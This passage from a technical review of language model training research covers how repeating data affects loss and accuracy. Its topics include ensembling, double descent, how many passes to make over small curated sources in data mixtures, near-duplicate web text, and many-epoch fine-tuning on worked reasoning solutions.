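Averaging several models helped even more than enlarging one. Kim and colleagues trained models on the same text with different random seeds and averaged their scores for each possible next token. Averaging three models with 300 million parameters each gave a loss below 3.43, the limit they projected for a single model of unlimited size. They projected a loss of 3.17 for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, but this rests on one extrapolation applied to the results of another, so it is less reliable than the measured results. They estimated that ordinary training would need 3.75 times as much data to match their best group of five models.

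The models that worked best in large groups trained for about twice as many epochs as the best single models, with half the weight decay. This fits Cheng and Spiegel's account, in which much of the damage near the interpolation threshold comes from relying on a single fit. Averaging may cancel the errors each model makes by overfitting. Kim and colleagues prefer another explanation, that each model learns different useful features of the text. They did not compare the benefit of averaging on repeated and fresh text, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

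A group of models takes more compute to run than a single model, so the researchers also trained one model on text generated by eight others, mixed with the original text. This model kept 83% of the group's improvement at an eighth of the group's size. A model trained partly on text from another model of the same size also improved, although it had no new source of information.

The arrangement of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong compared ordinary epochs with training on each chunk of the corpus several times in a row before moving to the next. Consecutive repeats raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, while changing the order of the chunks within each epoch made almost no difference. They also tried splitting words into different tokens on each pass, so that the model rarely processed the same sequence twice. This raised the loss slightly at up to four epochs but lowered it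 by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 epochs.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models mask text at random, so each pass over a document can give them a different task, which may help them tolerate repetition. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that they outperform next-token models when data are scarce, and uses the 2023 formula to compare how much each type gains from repeated text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* suggests that regularization explains some of this difference. The weight decay that suited next-token models also substantially lowered the loss of diffusion models, and when both had strong weight decay, their losses were comparable at every size tested. Diffusion models can still overfit, as they did on Tiny Shakespeare, so their greater tolerance for repetition is not evidence of a second descent.

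### Does the loss fall again?

None of these scaling laws can represent a second descent, so evidence of one has to come from individual training runs. The 2023 formula levels off, while the newer penalties keep growing indefinitely, and Lovelace and colleagues state that their law does not capture double descent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* proposes a law in which the effects of model size and data depend on each other. This law fits better than the Chinchilla formula, but the paper concentrates on strongly regularized models, where a peak is least likely.

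| Study | Longest training | After the loss rises |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1,500 epochs | Falls again in runs on 100 million tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | Epoch count tuned for the lowest loss | No second fall reported |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 16 epochs | No second fall reported |
| Chai and Xiong | 32 epochs, or 64 for the three smallest models | Keeps rising in the larger models |

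Short training is the most obvious reason a study might miss a second descent. Chai and Xiong's largest model reached its lowest measured loss at four epochs, and by 32 epochs its loss was 0.59 bits per byte higher and rising faster than before. In another experiment, two of their larger models still had falling training loss after 32 passes over 100 million tokens. These models had not finished fitting their text, so test loss may still have been rising toward a peak.

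Choosing the best epoch count can hide a second descent, just as early stopping can. Kim and colleagues searched for settings where a slight change to any one of them, in either direction, made results worse. This search would settle at the first minimum and miss a lower one beyond a peak. Their results for model size with ordinary weight decay are also inconclusive, because they tested only one model past the best size.

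Strong regularization can remove the peak in loss altogether. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work on regression which predicts that, with the best possible regularization, loss falls steadily even where an unregularized model would show double descent. Their regularized language models behaved as predicted, but that doesn't show whether the unregularized models would eventually have improved again.

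Lovelace and colleagues tested their law on the 2023 data using only runs of up to 64 epochs. In the runs on 100 million tokens, the rise came at 200 epochs, so this limit would exclude any second descent.

The 2023 runs on 100 million tokens are the best evidence that repeating a whole corpus can produce double descent in a language model. The loss was lowest at roughly 20 to 60 epochs, well before it rose, so training through the peak to the second fall doesn't seem to have produced a better model.

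A clearer test would be to train a model with several hundred million parameters on 100 million tokens for a thousand epochs or more, without weight decay, and record training and test loss throughout. By the storage estimates above, a model with about 80 million parameters could hold that much text, so this one would have more than enough capacity. If test loss started to fall a second time only when training loss neared its minimum, the pattern would match the image experiments.

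## When is repetition worth its cost in data mixtures and fine-tuning?

Repetition is worthwhile when repeating a small source improves the model more on the text a developer cares about than training on the fresh text it replaces. In the pretraining mixtures described below, the best number of passes over such a source ranged from 2 to 48, depending on the token budget and model size. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning problems can benefit from even more repetition, with accuracy improving over dozens of passes while test loss gets worse.

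### What a developer gains from a small source

Experiments that repeat randomly chosen documents can measure only the harm of repetition. But if a developer wants a model that is good at biomedical text and has only 120 million tokens of it, another pass over that text may teach the model more about medicine than the same number of new web tokens would.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, trained models with 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters on web pages mixed with small curated sources. These sources were WikiText, which contains 117 million tokens of Wikipedia's good and featured articles, and 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. They judged each mixture only by its loss on held-out text from the curated sources.

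One comparison used a 757-million-parameter model trained on about 3.8 billion tokens, with both sources in the mixture. When each source made up 7.5% of the tokens, the model made about 2.4 passes over each and reached an average loss of 2.85 nats. At 17.5% each, or about 5.6 passes, the loss was 2.77 nats, the lowest of any mixture tested.

The extra passes that produced the gain of 0.08 nats replaced a fifth of the training budget that would otherwise have gone to web text. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how this affected the loss on web pages. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implies that losing that much web text would raise this loss by about 0.07 nats if the curated text taught the model nothing about web pages. The actual increase is probably smaller, since an encyclopedia article also teaches ordinary English. But the mixture is clearly good only for a developer who cares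 mainly about encyclopedic and biomedical text.

Giving up a smaller share of the budget raises the loss much less. By the same formula, giving up 2% would raise the loss on web pages by about 0.005 nats. That share would be enough for 19 passes over a source of 4 million tokens.

### The same source with a larger budget

Developers often choose a mixture by testing several in short training runs and using the best one in the full run. This goes wrong when one source is small, because

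passes = share of tokens × total tokens ÷ size of the source.

If the share stays fixed while the budget grows 16-fold, the number of passes also grows 16-fold. The table shows the best share of WikiText that Zhou and colleagues found at each budget for their largest and smallest models, and the number of passes each share implies.

| Training tokens | Best share, 1.17 billion parameters | Passes | Best share, 30 million parameters | Passes |
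|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 95% | 3.8 |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 90% | 7.2 |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 75% | 12 |
| 3.74 billion | 15% | 4.8 | 75% | 24 |

In a test on 234 million tokens, the larger model does best when trained only on WikiText. Using the same mixture at 3.74 billion tokens would mean 32 passes over WikiText, but the best number is about five. For this model, the best number of passes carries over to a larger budget better than the best share of WikiText does. For the smallest model, the best share hardly changes while the best number of passes rises 12-fold, so neither quantity carries over reliably for every model.

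Zhou and colleagues recommend shrinking the data source in proportion to the token budget, as the developers of the MiniMax-01 language model had done earlier. If a test run uses a sixteenth of the tokens and a sixteenth of WikiText, any given WikiText share produces the same number of passes over WikiText as in the full run. For the largest model, this test picked a WikiText share of 5% and the ordinary short test picked 100%, while the best share in the full run was 15%.

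Zhou and colleagues describe this as an error of only 0.10, but it means using a third of the right amount of WikiText. The shrunken tests chose too little curated text at all five model sizes, for both WikiText and PubMed. Their error was largest for the smallest model, where the shrunken test chose 20% and the best share was 75%. The ordinary short tests always chose too much. The penalty that Lovelace and colleagues measured may explain the low estimates, because in their law the same number of passes does more harm when there is less unique text.

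The method's main advantage is that testing each mixture takes only about 6% of the full run's tokens. A developer who can use 19% can run ordinary tests at two budgets and extrapolate the trend in the number of passes. For the largest model on WikiText, this extrapolation came within 9 percentage points of the best share, about as close as the shrunken test.

### The same source with a larger model

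A repetition count chosen on a small model can also be wrong for a large one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) always used 100 million tokens of curated text, kept it at 80% of the training tokens, and filled the rest with fresh web text. Each extra pass over the curated text therefore added 125 million tokens to training.

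On text derived from Wikipedia, the best number of passes tested fell from 48 at 35 million parameters to 32 at 50 million and 24 at 80 million. The trend was less regular on Proof-Pile-2, a collection of formal mathematics and code, where the best numbers for the same three sizes were 12, 16 and 8.

They then trained models with 520 million parameters on Proof-Pile-2. Eight passes gave a loss about 0.52 nats lower than 16 passes, and repeating the comparison with new random seeds gave a difference of 0.51 nats. The loss was lower with eight passes in all twelve paired runs. This is strong evidence that repetition was harmful, because the models that made 16 passes had trained for twice as long and on twice as much fresh web text.

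Reusing a small model's repetition count for a larger model can raise the loss much more. On PubMed abstracts, the count that worked best at 80 million parameters gave a 520-million-parameter model a loss 0.85 nats above its best. On court opinions from the Caselaw Access Project, the difference was 2.49 nats.

Test loss on the curated text is the sum of the training loss on that text and the gap between the two. More passes lower the training loss but widen the gap, and the best count is where these effects balance. Wang and Kanamori describe a similar balance with a simple formula for the loss after r passes,

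L = A + B ÷ √r + P × N × r,

where N is the number of parameters, A is a constant for each model size, and B and P are constants for each source. The B term shrinks with more passes, and the P term grows faster in larger models. Setting the slope to zero gives the best count:

r = (B ÷ (2 × P × N))^(2/3).

Doubling the model's size should therefore cut the best count by about 37%. The formula, fitted only to results from models with up to 80 million parameters, predicted best counts of 9.7 for PubMed and 11.4 for court opinions at 200 million parameters. The measured values were 11 and 12.

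The formula was less accurate when extended to 520 million parameters. It gives about 5 passes for PubMed and 6 for court opinions, but the lowest measured losses came at 8 and 12. Wang and Kanamori tested only seven pass counts at that size, so the true minimum for PubMed could be a little below 8. The result for court opinions is harder to explain that way, and the formula also gave too few passes for Proof-Pile-2. The best number of passes appears to fall more slowly with model size than the formula implies.

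Because exact predictions are unreliable, Wang and Kanamori suggest using small models to pick three candidate numbers of passes over the data, then testing only those on the large model. Their shortlists were 4, 8 and 12 passes for PubMed and 8, 12 and 16 for court opinions. Each included the best of the seven numbers tested at 520 million parameters. They estimate that this would use about 66% less compute than testing all seven on the large model, including the compute for the small models.

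Li and colleagues found the opposite trend: the best repetition count rose slightly as models grew. The difference probably comes from the supply of unique text. Wang and Kanamori gave every model the same 100 million curated tokens. Li and colleagues increased the token budget with model size and kept the subject's share fixed, so larger models had more unique text at any given repetition count. When a whole corpus is repeated, the best number of epochs is also much more stable if the corpus grows with the model.

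### Accidental duplicates

Web data also contains unintended repetition. Developers remove many of the copies with software that looks for identical or nearly identical text. Kazdan and colleagues cite such methods from as early as 1997, along with a 2022 paper by Lee and colleagues on deduplicating language model training data. Developers can still repeat documents deliberately after deduplication. The developers of K2-V2 and Olmo 3 repeated documents they had reason to value, whereas the repetition in raw web data depends on what other sites happened to copy.

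Software that compares wording misses translations and close paraphrases. Kazdan and colleagues tested whether these act like copies in training by comparing documents' gradients, the directions in which training on each document would move the model's weights. They took 1,000 educational web pages and altered each one in several ways, including translating it into Chinese, French and German. In weaker models, a page and its altered version often had gradients no more alike than those of two unrelated pages, but in more capable models the two gradients were consistently more alike.

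A capable model may therefore learn less that is new from a second version of the same content. Suppose a corpus has n documents that express only K different meanings, all equally common, and let ρ be the similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues derive that the corpus is worth about

n ÷ (1 + ρ × (n − 1) ÷ K)

independent documents. A million documents with 100,000 meanings would be worth about 500,000 independent ones to a model with ρ = 0.1, but only about 100,000 to a model with ρ = 0.9. By this formula, an extra document is never worth less than nothing. It describes wasted training and can't explain why repeated text sometimes does more harm than deleting it would.

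Large corpora also seem to contain disproportionately many near-duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues used a separate model to turn about 190 million web pages into vectors that reflect their meaning, then measured how similar each page was to its closest neighbor. In samples of up to about a million pages, the similarity rose steadily with sample size. Beyond ten million pages, it rose much faster, even though the corpus had already been deduplicated. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, the faster rise began in samples about a tenth as large.

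The evidence that this harms larger models more is weaker. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models capable enough to recognize translations, so they used exact copies. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, drawing repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small pools hardly affected the smallest models but raised the loss of the larger ones considerably.

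Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. Each model trained on a compute-optimal number of tokens, so the largest trained on about ten times as many tokens as the smallest and saw each document about ten times as often. A test on a small model can therefore miss the harm that duplicates will do in a larger run, for much the same reason that a short test leads to the wrong share of WikiText. The experiment can't show that larger models treat translations as copies, because exact copies have identical gradients in any model.

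### Mixing fresh text into fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually trains only on a small dataset, so the model sees no fresh text between repeats. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, studied this with 150-million-parameter models and a total budget of 4 billion tokens. The target data were 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following examples. After a certain number of epochs on the target data, loss on new text of the same kind began to rise.

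Kotha and Liang then mixed general web text into the fine-tuning stage and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same. Developers often mix in general text to keep a model from forgetting its general skills, but here it also lowered the loss on the target data. The improvement was equivalent to having 1.09 to 1.87 times as much target data, depending on the subject, with code gaining the least. The paper's text lists the largest gain for instruction following, but a figure caption lists it for mathematics.

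Moving some of the target data into pretraining helped too. In a stronger setup with a single learning-rate schedule for both stages, the best arrangements had the same effect as using 1.53 times as much target data for code, 2.49 times for mathematics and 4.80 times for instruction following. When three quarters of the code examples appeared early, adding web text at the end no longer helped.

Both changes space out the repeats, which may keep the model from overfitting the small dataset. Chai and Xiong's results on whole corpora are consistent with this explanation, since training on the same chunk several times in a row did far more harm than ordinary epochs.

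The benefit also appeared in accuracy tests on larger models. When Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, adding general text improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque, a language with little text online, by 2%.

### Many passes over a few worked solutions

The strongest case for repetition comes from teaching models to reason. Developers do this by fine-tuning a pretrained model on worked solutions, called long chains of thought, that can run to thousands of tokens before the final answer. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compared many passes over a few solutions with a single pass over many.

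Every run in the table made 51,200 updates, each on one solution. The scores are average accuracies on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column gives the share of training tokens that Olmo3-7B ranked as most likely, a measure of how well it had memorized the solutions.

| Epochs | Different solutions | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Training tokens predicted by Olmo3-7B |
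|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Olmo3-7B scored more than twice as high after 128 passes over 400 solutions as after one pass over 51,200. Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate using the single-epoch run, so the comparison did not favor repetition. Too much repetition hurt Qwen3-4B, which did best at eight epochs and lost more than half of that accuracy by 128.

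As the number of epochs increased, Olmo3-7B's training loss approached zero and its loss on new worked solutions rose, which is overfitting by the usual measure. Kotha and Liang also found that too many epochs raise the loss on new text, so the disagreement is mostly about what counts as success.

Loss and accuracy can diverge because a problem has many correct solutions. Suppose the held-out solution continues with "therefore", but the model gives most of the probability to "so" and only 0.001 to "therefore". The loss on that token is 6.9 nats, although either word leads to the same answer. A model that is confident in its own way of writing solutions can therefore have a high loss on someone else's and still answer correctly. In pretraining, the goal is to predict other people's text, so this overconfidence is a failure.

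Repetition also taught the models to finish their responses. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch and 89% after 32. An unfinished response has no final answer and scores zero. Dividing accuracy by these rates suggests that about 72% of finished responses were correct after one epoch and 44% after 32. The model probably finishes easy problems more often, so the drop doesn't mean that its reasoning got worse. But the higher completion rate could account for the whole gain in accuracy.

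Another likely reason memorization did so little damage is that the models had already learned mathematics and science in pretraining, so the solutions may mainly have taught them to use that knowledge. In one experiment, Olmo3-7B scored 29.3% on GPQA after 16 passes over 400 solutions whose final answers were all wrong, compared with 23.4% after training on correct solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong answers may have come from harder and more instructive problems. They do not claim to have explained why repetition helps.

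Repeating a few solutions did not make the models forget more. Olmo3-7B lost less accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after many passes over 200 solutions than after one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates.

More solutions still helped when the number of passes stayed the same. With solutions written by a stronger model, average accuracy was 26.1% after 16 passes over 400 solutions and 35.5% after 16 passes over 1,600, which took four times as many updates. Repeating a smaller set works better when the number of updates is fixed, but a developer who can train for longer has reason to collect more solutions as well.
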